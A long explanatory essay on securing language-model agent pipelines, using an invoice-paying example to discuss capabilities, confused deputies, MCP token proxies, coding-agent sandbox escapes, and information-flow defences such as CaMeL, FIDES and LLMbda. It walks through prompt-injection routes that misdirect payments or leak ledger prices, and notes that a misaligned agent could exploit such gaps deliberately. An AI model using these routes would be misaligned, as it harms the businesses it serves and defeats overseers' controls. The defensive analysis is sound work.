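The supervisor gives the payer the forwarder and keeps the revoker. The payer uses the forwarder as it would use the ledger, until the supervisor calls the revoker and the payer's messages stop reaching the ledger. If the payer had passed its access on to a sub-agent, the sub-agent would lose it at the same moment, because it also had only the forwarder. The supervisor doesn't need to track who received copies.

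seL4 also has revocation built in. The kernel records which capabilities programs derived from which others, and one call can remove everything derived from a given capability. If a manager built a whole subsystem from one block of memory, revoking the capability to that block removes all the subsystem's authority. Neither method undoes anything a program did while it still had the right, so a payment already sent stays sent.

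### The take-grant result

If programs can pass rights to one another, a designer needs to know where the rights could end up after any number of steps. The take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder published in 1977, represents the system as a graph. The nodes are programs and objects, and an arrow from one node to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Two rights control how the others spread:

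- **Take:** if S has this right over X, S can copy to itself any right that X holds.
- **Grant:** if S has this right over X, S can give X a copy of any right that S holds.

Programs can also create new nodes and remove rights, but only take and grant can add an arrow between two existing nodes. Rights therefore spread only along links that already exist. To find out whether the payer's bank right could ever reach the reader, the designer checks whether any chain of take or grant arrows now connects the payer and the reader, ignoring direction. Lipton and Snyder showed that a computer can answer such questions in time proportional to the size of the graph.

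The direction of an arrow doesn't matter because programs can usually reverse it. Suppose A has the grant right over B and over itself. A can give B a copy of the capability A holds over itself, and B then has the grant right over A.

Elkaduwe and colleagues adapted the take-grant model to seL4's design and checked the result in Isabelle/HOL. To their knowledge, this was the first machine-checked proof of a take-grant model. Their version drops the take right, since in seL4 the sender's capabilities authorise every transfer. It also requires a special right, which stands for unused memory, to create anything. Trustworthy Systems' *Technical Information* explains that the kernel allocates no memory on its own, so limiting a subsystem's capabilities also limits the memory it can use up.

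A subsystem, in this model, is a set of programs joined by chains of grant rights. The main theorem is:

```
if a subsystem's rights over an existing object x are within c now,
then they are within c after any sequence of operations
```

The proof is by induction on the number of operations, so it is enough to show that no single operation can increase the subsystem's rights over x. The hardest case is a program giving a member of the subsystem a right over x. The program must have the grant right over that member, so it already belongs to the subsystem, and the subsystem already has the right being given. Creating an object adds rights only over the new object. Reading and writing data moves no capabilities, and the remaining operations only remove them.

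In the invoice pipeline, the company could give the reader a capability to write to the planner, give the planner one to write to the payer, and allow no grant rights between the three. The reader could then send the planner data indefinitely, run any code, and start any number of sub-agents without acquiring a capability to the bank.

Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, this theorem treats the subsystems as separate only after the program that set them up is gone, because that program's grant right over all of them joins them into one subsystem. Many agent systems have an orchestrator that keeps running and handing out tools throughout a job. If it kept the grant right over every agent, the theorem would limit only the rights the agents hold collectively. The designer would then have to show that the orchestrator's code never passes the bank right to the reader.

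Elkaduwe and colleagues sketched how to connect their model to the kernel but didn't prove the connection. *An Abstract Take/Grant Security Model*, Data61's readme for a later version of the proofs, states that the model has no formal connection to seL4's code and doesn't fully describe the kernel's behaviour. The theorem tracks capabilities, not information, so it doesn't rule out the reader's data reaching the payer through the planner. It also doesn't cover covert channels.

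Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved authority confinement for a fuller model of the kernel in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), and the result carries over to the C code. To get this result, they restricted the theorem to systems in which an untrusted component may exchange data with other components, but not capabilities. One reason is that a sender that can place a capability in the receiver's tables may later be able to remove capabilities from them. Because of this restriction, delegation between components has to go through a trusted component, which the theorem does not cover and whose code needs its own proof. They also left for later work a proof that the system starts with the intended distribution of rights.

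This restriction is probably easy to live with in an agent pipeline, since agents mostly send each other text.

### Can capabilities be confined and revoked?

For decades, critics argued that capability systems could not stop rights from spreading. The most influential argument came from Boebert in 1984. He considered a system with a public level and a secret level. Secret programs may read public memory but not write to it, so that they cannot leak secrets. A public program holds a capability to write to public memory and can store a copy of it there, as if it were data. A secret program can then read the capability and use it to write secrets to public memory.

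Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works in the system Boebert described. But the attack depends on programs being able to send capabilities wherever they can send data, and nearly all capability systems keep the two apart. In those systems, a program with the right to read data from a piece of memory cannot get a capability out of it. Miller and colleagues cite a proof by Shapiro and Weber that a system with independent controls on the two kinds of transfer can enforce Boebert's rule. Heiser says seL4 resists the attack because the kernel stores and protects all capabilities.

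Miller and Shapiro also build a one-way link that meets Boebert's challenge. The sender gets an object that can only write integers to a shared variable, and the receiver gets an object that can only read that variable. A graph of permissions can't rule out a capability passing through the link, so one has to read the few lines of code to see that only integers can. Their claim covers only overt communication, not signals hidden in timing.

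Wallach and colleagues similarly worried that any two programs that can exchange references can share their rights without the system checking. Miller and colleagues replied that the designer can withhold the channel. That is true, but less helpful for agents that have to communicate. Even over a channel that carries only data, the reader could persuade the payer to use its bank right. Access-control lists don't prevent this either, so the problem is a poor reason to prefer them to capabilities.

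Critics also held that nobody can take a capability back. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation is "infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references. The standard reply is the caretaker, a forwarder that can be disabled to revoke access. Miller and colleagues concede that the recipient keeps its capability to the forwarder, but once disabled, the forwarder no longer passes requests on.

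The caretaker has drawbacks, though. The sender has to insert it before handing over the right. Long chains of forwarders can slow a system down, although the capability systems KeyKOS and EROS reduce the delay by caching. Forwarders also complicate security investigations, because a list of the programs with permission to use a compromised object leaves out every program that reaches it through a forwarder.

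In a mailing-list post, Frantz (2015) responds to Jerry Leichter, who liked *Capability Myths Demolished* but thought it cheated a bit by answering complaints with extensions to the capability model. This criticism seems weak for revocation, since Redell published his method in 1974, and Miller and Shapiro build the caretaker using only what the 1966 design provided. It is stronger for confinement, where the paper's reply depends on keeping capabilities separate from data. Miller and colleagues say that the objections about revocation and confinement are both correct if capabilities behave like copyable keys. Most of the credentials that agents use on the internet behave this way.

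### A narrower right for the payer

Suppose the £40,000 invoice came from a supplier called Calder Print. The company moves the bank credential out of the payer and into a payment monitor, a small program with no model in it. An accounts clerk has the monitor create a capability to pay Calder Print up to £40,000 in total until 31 March, using the account number in the supplier register. The payer receives this capability and no other access to the bank.

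| Component | Can reach before | Can reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accounts mailbox (read only); PDF program; planner, by sending records | Unchanged |
| Planner | Order database and supplier register (both read only); payer, by sending requests | Unchanged |
| Payer | Any account the bank will pay, for any amount the bank allows; payment ledger | Calder Print's registered account, up to £40,000 in total, until 31 March; payment ledger |
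| Payment monitor | Does not exist | The bank, with the full credential; supplier register (read only) |

When the payer requests a payment, the monitor checks the date and whether the amount fits within what remains of the ceiling. It then deducts the amount and instructs the bank. The request contains an amount but no account number, so wrong digits no longer affect where the money goes, whether the reader took them from the invoice by mistake or a stranger put them there.

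The kernel ensures that the payer can reach the bank only through the monitor. It does not track suppliers or amounts of money, so the monitor's code has to enforce the ceiling and the date, and is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Checking such a short program is much easier than predicting what a model will do with an invoice.

The benefit also depends on how the company hands out the rights. If it has 200 suppliers and gives the payer a capability with a high limit for each, a hijacked payer still can't pay a stranger, but it can overpay all 200. The company can limit the loss much more tightly by starting a new payer session for each approved invoice and giving that session a single capability. Somebody then has to approve each capability, and if the planner did so, a hijacked planner could approve anything.

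Even the narrowest capability limits only what the payer can reach, not how well it uses that access. The payer could send Calder Print £40,000 for goods that never arrived. The company can be sure only that payments made with this capability will total no more than £40,000 and go to a supplier it knows. A program with several legitimate rights can also use one of them for the wrong purpose. In a well-known example, a user tricks a compiler into overwriting its own billing file.

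### Keeping tokens out of the model's context

A bank's online service cannot read seL4's tables, so it would probably identify the payer's right by a token, a secret string like an API key. The token might carry all the limits in the table, but it is still data, so if the scaffold puts it into the model's context, the model can copy it into an email, a tool argument or a record for another agent. This might happen through an injected instruction or by mistake, and anyone who received the copy could use it.

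Boebert's attack works here for the same reason as in his original example. Miller and colleagues note that his result holds in any system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data, and in a model's context both are just text. The limits on a stolen token would still apply, so a thief could use it only to pay Calder Print. But we could no longer use the take-grant result to determine who might hold the token, because the token could spread along any channel that carries text.

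The scaffold therefore has to hold the token and give the model only a local label, such as `payment_right_1`, much like the placeholder secrets in *Tracekit Box*. The scaffold looks up labels in a separate table for each session, so a label copied into an email grants no authority outside that session. This is close to the capability list of 1966, with the scaffold in place of the operating system.

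For this to work, the scaffold must choose the table by which session produced the output, never by anything in the text. If the reader and the payer share a scaffold and a bug makes it choose the wrong table, the reader can use the payer's right without seeing the token.

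## Confused deputies: programs led to misuse their authority

A program can misuse a right that nobody has stolen or copied. The standard example, from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is a compiler that overwrote a billing file in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers ran a Fortran compiler that the company kept in a system directory called SYSX. To learn which features of the language people used, Tymshare's programmers had the compiler record statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. So that it could write there, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`.

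The compiler also let a customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer had learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler couldn't refuse to write output files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. Nor could it refuse to write anything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever anyone added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence, and to notice the change, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

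Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer's rights and its own licence. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which it was using. A program in this position is a confused deputy. The problem arises when a deputy has authority from more than one source, the requester names the target, and nothing ties that name to the requester's own rights.

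*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a formal definition. For a user U, a deputy D and a right r over an object o, it has four conditions:

```
U does not have the right (o, r)
D has the right (o, r)
U sends D a request
as a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r)
```

The billing file fits the definition, but so does the statistics file. No customer could write to `(SYSX)STAT`, yet every customer's request caused the compiler to write to it, as Tymshare intended. The definition doesn't specify who chose the target, so it covers almost any useful service that does something its users can't do themselves.

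### Escalation, injection and misalignment

The Tymshare compiler used its own right on a file the customer had chosen. This was not privilege escalation, because the customer gained no new right. But a confused deputy can lead to escalation. In Heiser's version of the story, a user has the compiler write its output over the system's password file, having written her program so that the output gives her new privileges.

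Prompt injection is a way to get a request to a model, and it doesn't always involve a confused deputy. If a sentence in an invoice makes the model reading it record the wrong date, the sender has gained little, because the sender could have written the wrong date on the invoice.

A program can also become a confused deputy without an injection. Suppose the accounts clerk, whose instructions the planner is supposed to follow, asks it about orders that only the directors may see. The planner might answer, because it can read the whole order database.

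A misaligned deputy can misuse its authority without receiving a request. If the payer overpays a supplier because of an aim it acquired in training, tying requests to their senders' rights won't help.

### How a capability removes the original problem

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's rights, and the system would refuse to open `(SYSX)BILL`. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

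With a capability, the program doesn't have to make this choice. The two designs compare as follows:

```
With names
  customer: run the compiler, debugging output to "(SYSX)BILL"
  compiler: open "(SYSX)BILL"
  system:   the compiler may write to SYSX, so allow it

With capabilities
  customer: run the compiler, debugging output to c
  compiler: write the debugging output using c
  compiler: write the statistics using s
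```

Here `c` is a capability that the customer already holds, and `s` is the compiler's own capability to the statistics file. The customer has no capability to the billing file and cannot ask for output there, so the attack fails before the compiler starts. `c` both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it, so the compiler doesn't look up a name. The statistics file is also safe, because the customer doesn't hold `s`.

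Heiser calls this principle "no designation without authority" and says access-control lists cannot solve the problem. Tymshare's system call did block this attack, so a fairer claim may be that such repairs work for one case at a time.

### A deputy that chooses by reading text

The capability solution relies on conditions that held for the compiler but don't hold for a language-model agent. One is that the customer and the compiler used the same system, so the customer could pass a capability along with the request. A supplier who emails an invoice can send only text. If the scaffold looks up a name from that text in the payer's table of rights, it applies the payer's authority to something the supplier named, just as the compiler at Tymshare applied its own authority to a file the customer named.

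The compiler's code also fixed which capability went with which job. A programmer wrote `s` into the line that recorded statistics, and customers couldn't change it. A model chooses which capability to use at every step, after reading a context that may include text from a stranger. Suppose the payer has `payment_right_1` for Calder Print and `payment_right_2` for another supplier. An injected sentence can't create a third right, but it can influence which of the two the model uses and how much it pays. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly argues that capabilities address the problem for a single call, but that a program that works through many steps may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once.

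Finally, the compiler had one requester per run, whereas an agent may read text from its operator, its user and several outsiders in one context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit call. Developers also generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

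Capabilities cannot prevent all confused deputy attacks, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk show in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which also gives the first formal definition of freedom from these attacks for programs. Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that under a strict capability discipline the confused deputy "cannot arise". A post on a forum for capability researchers, *Confused deputy*, says that capabilities would be enough if the deputy referred to things only by capabilities, but that many ordinary deputies don't do this. A model that reads a supplier's name in an email and then picks a matching payment right doesn't do it either.

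Most agents are far from this standard. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three limit which tools a model can call. The paper calls this a capability gate, using "capability" in yet another sense. By default, none of the toolkits checks whether the specific values in a call are authorised.

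To test the consequences, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed output in place of a hijacked model. The output was a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code executed it on a mock payment system. A separate checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on a list written by the operator. The list has to come from outside the model, or an injection that changed the call could change the list too.

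In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models, one of which never did. Better models clearly help, but these averages are much too high for an agent with access to a bank, and a low rate in one test doesn't guarantee that a model will resist the next attack.

### Limiting a deputy to its requester's rights

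One response is to run a separate deputy for each requester, with only that requester's rights. The clerk's planner would then be unable to read the directors' orders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends this to chains of delegation by limiting the deputy to the rights that everyone in the chain has:

```
deputy's rights = rights(1) ∩ rights(2) ∩ ... ∩ rights(n)
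```

Deputies often exist to do things their requesters can't, which this rule would prevent. Tymshare's compiler could not have recorded its statistics, because no customer could write to the statistics file. A supplier has no rights at the company's bank, so a payer limited to the supplier's rights could never pay anybody. The designer could instead treat the supplier as a source of information and leave it out of the chain. The payer would then keep its rights, but the supplier's text could still influence how it used them.

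The rule therefore suits a shared assistant whose users all have their own accounts and rights. It protects much less against documents from strangers. Separate deputies also can't do work that requires access to several requesters' data at once. If a new planner were started for each supplier, it wouldn't detect that two suppliers had billed for the same delivery.

### Rights for a single action

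Another response is to give the deputy a right to one exact action, which expires when the deputy uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system that allows outside text to serve as evidence but not as authority. When a model proposes an action, trusted code outside the model does the following:

1. It writes the action in a standard form, with every field listed.
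2. It checks where each field's value came from and what could have influenced the choice. A file path from an error log may fill the path field once trusted code has validated it, but the log may not choose the tool or mark the change as approved.
3. It checks that the effects of any code or command in the action are exactly those authorised.
4. It uses up a right that is valid only for this action, and then runs the tool.

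Santos-Grueiro tested the system on 400 coding tasks. It let through no unauthorised action, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Some of the other 169 would probably have failed even without the checks, because models also write bad patches and malformed output. A patch that passes the checks can still be wrong.

Someone also has to decide what each request permits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets", which states a goal but not which operations, recipients or records are allowed. If a model works out the permissions, an injected instruction could lead it to ask for too many. If users have to approve every action, they get tired and start to grant broad, lasting approvals. A company can write most of the rules for paying invoices in advance because the task is repetitive, but a general-purpose assistant is much harder to restrict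 this way.

### Proxy servers that hold users' tokens

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The agent's program, called the client, connects to servers that offer tools. Some servers are proxies that use tokens to access another company's service, such as a calendar or a file store, on a user's behalf.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how such a proxy can become a confused deputy. The outside service treats the proxy as a single client, no matter which agent program is using it. After a user approves the proxy once, the service may remember the approval and not ask again. If the proxy also lets new clients register themselves and doesn't ask the user about each one, an attacker's client can use the approval the user gave for a different client. The outside service checks only whether the user approved the proxy and,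 as at Tymshare, does not check the party behind the request.

The guidance requires proxies to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before contacting the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The July 2026 version of the protocol also discourages this kind of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

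Other rules restrict where a token can be used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not issued for it and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. The server must get a separate token to call that service. If it passed on the client's token instead, the service might accept that token as if the server had already checked it.

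A server may also give a client an identifier for stored work, such as a shopping cart. The guidance forbids servers to treat possession of this identifier as proof of who is calling, and advises them to link it to the user's account. Possession would be enough in a capability system, but someone could copy or guess these identifiers, so the extra check makes sense.

All this makes agents somewhat less convenient to use. The guidance recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when the agent needs them, but it also suggests requesting related permissions together to interrupt users less often. Each token then grants somewhat more access than the task requires.

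The rules tie a token to a user, a client and a server, but not to the text that caused the model to make a particular call. Even if a server follows every rule, an agent run by an approved client can read a hostile document and then make calls that pass all of these checks.

### Programs outside the sandbox that trust an agent's files

In some cases, the deputy is an ordinary program on the user's machine. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote files in the project folder, as it was allowed to, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on those files with rights the agent lacked. The agent therefore didn't have to break its sandbox.

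The settings files in a project folder can tell editor add-ons, version-control tools and task runners which programs to start. Developers have long trusted these files because a person usually wrote or reviewed them. A sandboxed agent may be unable to start a program on the host, but it can write a setting that makes one of these tools start it. The sandbox then fails to isolate the agent from the host, because it controls what the agent does but not what other programs do with the agent's output.

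In one finding, the request was more direct: the agent could ask a background service with broad rights over the machine to do work that the sandbox prevented the agent from doing. At least one finding involved an incomplete list of blocked operations, not a confused deputy. The sandbox blocked the dangerous operations on the list and allowed everything else.

Cohen and colleagues report that the makers fixed five of the seven problems. Cursor corrected several cases in which programs outside the sandbox trusted the agent's files. OpenAI patched a flaw in Codex, which had treated a command as safe because of its name without checking what its options could do. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing an injected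 prompt. Cohen and colleagues work for a company that sells protection against such problems, so they have an interest in emphasising the danger, but the makers' patches show that most of the flaws were real.

Google's reasoning applies only to attacks from outside. A misaligned agent could write the same kind of file without a hostile repository or a deceived user.

Patching individual programs also doesn't fix the underlying problem, because any other tool that reads the project folder could have the same flaw. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates anything that the host will run automatically, and tracking which files the agent wrote. They also recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. This comes closest to Hardy's solution, since a helper acting on the agent's files would then have no more authority than the agent.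 But some helpers would stop working, because they need network access or credentials that the sandbox withholds.

### An invoice with a request for the payer

Suppose Calder Print sends the company another invoice. The payer can pay Calder Print's registered account up to an approved limit, and it can read the payment ledger. The payment monitor also accepts a short reference, which will appear on Calder Print's bank statement. The invoice's payment instructions include a request to put in the reference the amount that the company last paid a rival printer.

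Calder Print cannot look up this figure itself because it has no access to the ledger. But the reader copies the request into its invoice record, and the planner passes it on with an otherwise valid payment. The payer looks up the figure, which it has the right to do, and puts it in the payment reference. The monitor checks the supplier, amount and date, finds them acceptable, and sends the payment. Calder Print can then read its competitor's price on its bank statement. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar path from an invoice inbox to an unauthorised payment, in which one agent hands the task to another without passing on the user's restriction to read-only work.

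A narrower payment right wouldn't prevent the leak, because the payment itself is legitimate. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what passes through cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. The payment reference is such a destination.

The company could have the clerk set the reference when creating the payment right, or stop the payer from reading other suppliers' entries in the ledger. Both changes would be fairly easy, because the company knows what a normal payment requires. However, some suppliers need a particular reference from the invoice to match a payment to it. To accept that text while keeping the ledger's figures out of the reference, the scaffold would have to track where each part of the text came from, which is what information-flow control does.

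## Information-flow control inside the scaffold

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from or who may see it, and checks the label wherever a program uses the data. In the Calder Print case, the scaffold would have labelled the rival's price as secret when the payer read it from the ledger. The label would have stayed with the price when the payer copied it into the payment reference, and the scaffold could have refused the payment because Calder Print can read that reference.

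Computer scientists have studied information-flow labels since the 1970s. Language models make them harder to use because a model turns everything it reads into one new text, and nobody can tell for certain which parts of the input shaped which parts of the output.

### Labels and how they combine

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. Data can carry either mark, both or neither, which gives four labels:

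| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| { } | Public and trusted | The company's own postal address |
| {U} | Public and untrusted | The text of an emailed invoice |
| {S} | Secret and trusted | Prices in the payment ledger |
| {U, S} | Secret and untrusted | A note comparing the invoice with those prices |

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result carries every mark that either of them had. Data may flow to a place only if that place accepts all its marks:

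```
label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)
x may flow to place p if label(x) ⊆ accepts(p)
```

Data marked neither untrusted (U) nor secret (S) can go anywhere, and data with both marks can go only where both are allowed. The labels {U} and {S} are not ordered relative to each other, because untrusted text may still be forbidden at a destination where secrets are allowed.

Labels can also list everyone who may read a piece of data and everyone who could have written it, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. If the clerk and the directors may read one figure, and the clerk and the auditor another, only the clerk may read their total. The total's list of writers combines those of both figures, because anyone who could have altered either figure could have altered the total.

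Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, build two basic rules from these labels:

- **Trusted action:** a tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted readers:** a call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data.

The permitted-readers rule would have stopped the Calder Print leak. It limits where secrets can go even when a prompt injection succeeds, but it doesn't prevent the injection, so hostile text could still determine what the agent sends.

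### What the kernel sees

A kernel cannot apply these rules by itself. It checks whether the payer may contact the payment monitor, but it has no record that five digits in the request came from the ledger and that the words around them came from an invoice.

Labels in the scaffold still depend on isolation. If code run by a tool could write to the scaffold's memory, it could erase the labels or skip the checks.

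### One context, one label

The simplest way to track labels through a model is to assume that everything in its context affected everything in its output:

```
label(context) = union of the labels of all messages in it
label(output)  = label(context)
```

This is safe but very restrictive. Once the payer has read an invoice and a ledger entry, every word it writes carries both marks, even a harmless payment reference. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this label creep and warns that it can make an agent unusable.

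Some researchers try to work out which messages influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds a smaller set of messages, regenerates the reply from those alone, and gives the new reply only their labels. The other approach is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that makes decisions.

### The dual-model pattern

The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the clerk asked for a summary of the latest invoice, the steps would be:

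1. The controller gives the clerk's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest invoice, to be stored as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the invoice and reports only that `$VAR1` now exists.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller gives the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text.

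The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so a sentence in the invoice cannot make it call a tool. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He worried that developers adding features would eventually let untrusted text reach the privileged model, and that an attacker could still persuade users to paste hostile text into their own requests.

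The pattern also has a flaw that he didn't notice at the time. Suppose the clerk says, "Pay the latest invoice." The privileged model plans to extract the account number and pass it to the payment tool. Hostile text in the invoice can't change this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, so that the payment tool sends the money there.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out this flaw in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced CaMeL. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

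```
invoice = read_latest_invoice()
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each value came from. Here `account` and `amount` both come from `invoice`, so both are untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against that tool's policy. The policy for `pay` might allow accounts from a trusted source and require the interpreter to ask the clerk about any other.

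The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model needs only the user's request, so its provider does not have to see the invoices. A smaller quarantined model could read them on the company's own machines.

Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, along with approval fatigue. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, adds that CaMeL checks each call separately and has no language for rules about a whole run. For example, a company could not easily state that a ledger entry must eventually follow every payment.

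### FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, hides less from its planning model. When a tool returns data, the scaffold compares each field's label with the label of the model's context. It shows the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged and stores the rest in variables. The model might therefore see a transaction's date and amount but not the free-text description that a stranger wrote.

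Sometimes the planner needs information from hidden text to choose the next step. FIDES lets it query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the planner could request a yes or no on whether an invoice needs a credit note, read the answer, and continue. The scaffold records the type of each answer in that answer's label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of untrusted influence, so a policy may allow it where it would block a sentence.

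FIDES's secrecy guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues use a property called explicit secrecy. In simplified form, let `g` be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent made when it started from state `s`:

```
if s ~ t, then g(s) ~ g(t)
```

As before, `~` means that two states look the same to the observer. The condition applies the same calls to both states, so it covers secrets that those calls copy into public places. But an agent starting from `t` might have made different calls, and an observer who sees which calls the agent made can learn something about the secret. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would, in effect, stop the agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

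### A leak through a branch not taken

CaMeL does track some influence of this kind. If a program sends an email only when a secret is large, CaMeL treats the email as secret-dependent and blocks it. Garby and colleagues argue that it misses a less direct version, which the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in 1974. Suppose a plan contains these lines, and the ledger price is secret:

```
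1  big = true
2  tmp = true
3  if ledger_price > 10000: tmp = false
4  if tmp: big = false
5  if big: email the supplier
```

| Line | Price above 10,000 | Price 10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sets `tmp` to false and marks it secret | Skipped, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| 4 | Skipped, so `big` stays true and public | Sets `big` to false, still public |
| 5 | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

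The supplier learns whether the price was above 10,000, yet `big` is public in both runs. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it executes an assignment to that variable. When the price is high, the program skips the assignment on line 4, so CaMeL updates no label there, even though the skip carries information about the price.

An outside attacker would find this gap hard to exploit in CaMeL, because the privileged model writes the plan before the system reads any untrusted data. The gap matters more if the privileged model is misaligned, since it could write such lines on purpose.

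The usual fix is to stop a program that tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret. The run above would then stop at line 3 if the price were high. It would send no email in either case, but someone who could see that it had stopped would still learn something about the price.

### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter is the scaffold that calls the model. They wrote the interpreter in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL, and proved theorems about that same program. To their knowledge, it is the first agent scaffold whose executable code has machine-checked security proofs.

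Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, clear the copy, use it for one question and then discard it. The dual-model pattern is therefore a few lines of code that a developer can change, instead of a fixed part of the design. LLMbda applies the repair described above to conversations, so code that runs because of a secret may not add a message to a public conversation.

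In words, the main theorem states that data an observer may not see cannot change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except by affecting whether the run finishes. The same theorem covers untrusted data if "may not see" means "carries the mark U". In slightly simplified notation:

```
for every observer level m:
    if C0 ~m C1 and e0 ~m e1,
    then D(C0, e0) and D(C1, e1), as seen at m, are compatible
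```

`C` is the conversation so far, `e` is the program with its data, and `~m` means that two of them differ only in ways hidden from level `m`. `D` gives the probability of each final result. Two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, are compatible if a third set, ω, is at least as large for every outcome and still adds up to no more than 1:

```
μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1
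```

For example, take a program whose trusted output is either "pay" or "hold", and run it on three invoices that differ only in their untrusted text:

| Outcome | Invoice A | Invoice B | Invoice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hold | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Does not finish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B are compatible, because 0.6 for "pay" and 0.4 for "hold" cover both and add up to 1. Covering A and C would take 0.6 for each outcome, which adds up to 1.2, so the theorem rules out a program that behaves like this on A and C.

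To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which replaces a computation with a blank as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see. This version gives the same probabilities for both inputs because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also gives every visible outcome at least the probability it has in a normal run. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω.

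The theorem is "termination-insensitive" because it lets hidden data affect whether a run finishes. If a policy check stops a run, the run counts as unfinished, so an observer can learn something about the hidden data from the fact that it stopped. Garby and colleagues show that the two sets of visible probabilities can differ by no more than the average chance of not finishing, which is 0.1 for A and B. If the program always finishes, the two sets must be identical. This bound applies to a single run. Repeated runs can leak more, as Garby and colleagues show for the loop in which CaMeL retries failed plans.

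"Probabilistic" means the theorem concerns the chances of each outcome. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs with different secrets can differ by chance even if nothing leaks. No single pair of runs can therefore show whether the property holds. The result also assumes that the model's reply is a random draw that depends only on the conversation. This assumption would fail if the provider let one customer's conversation affect another's.

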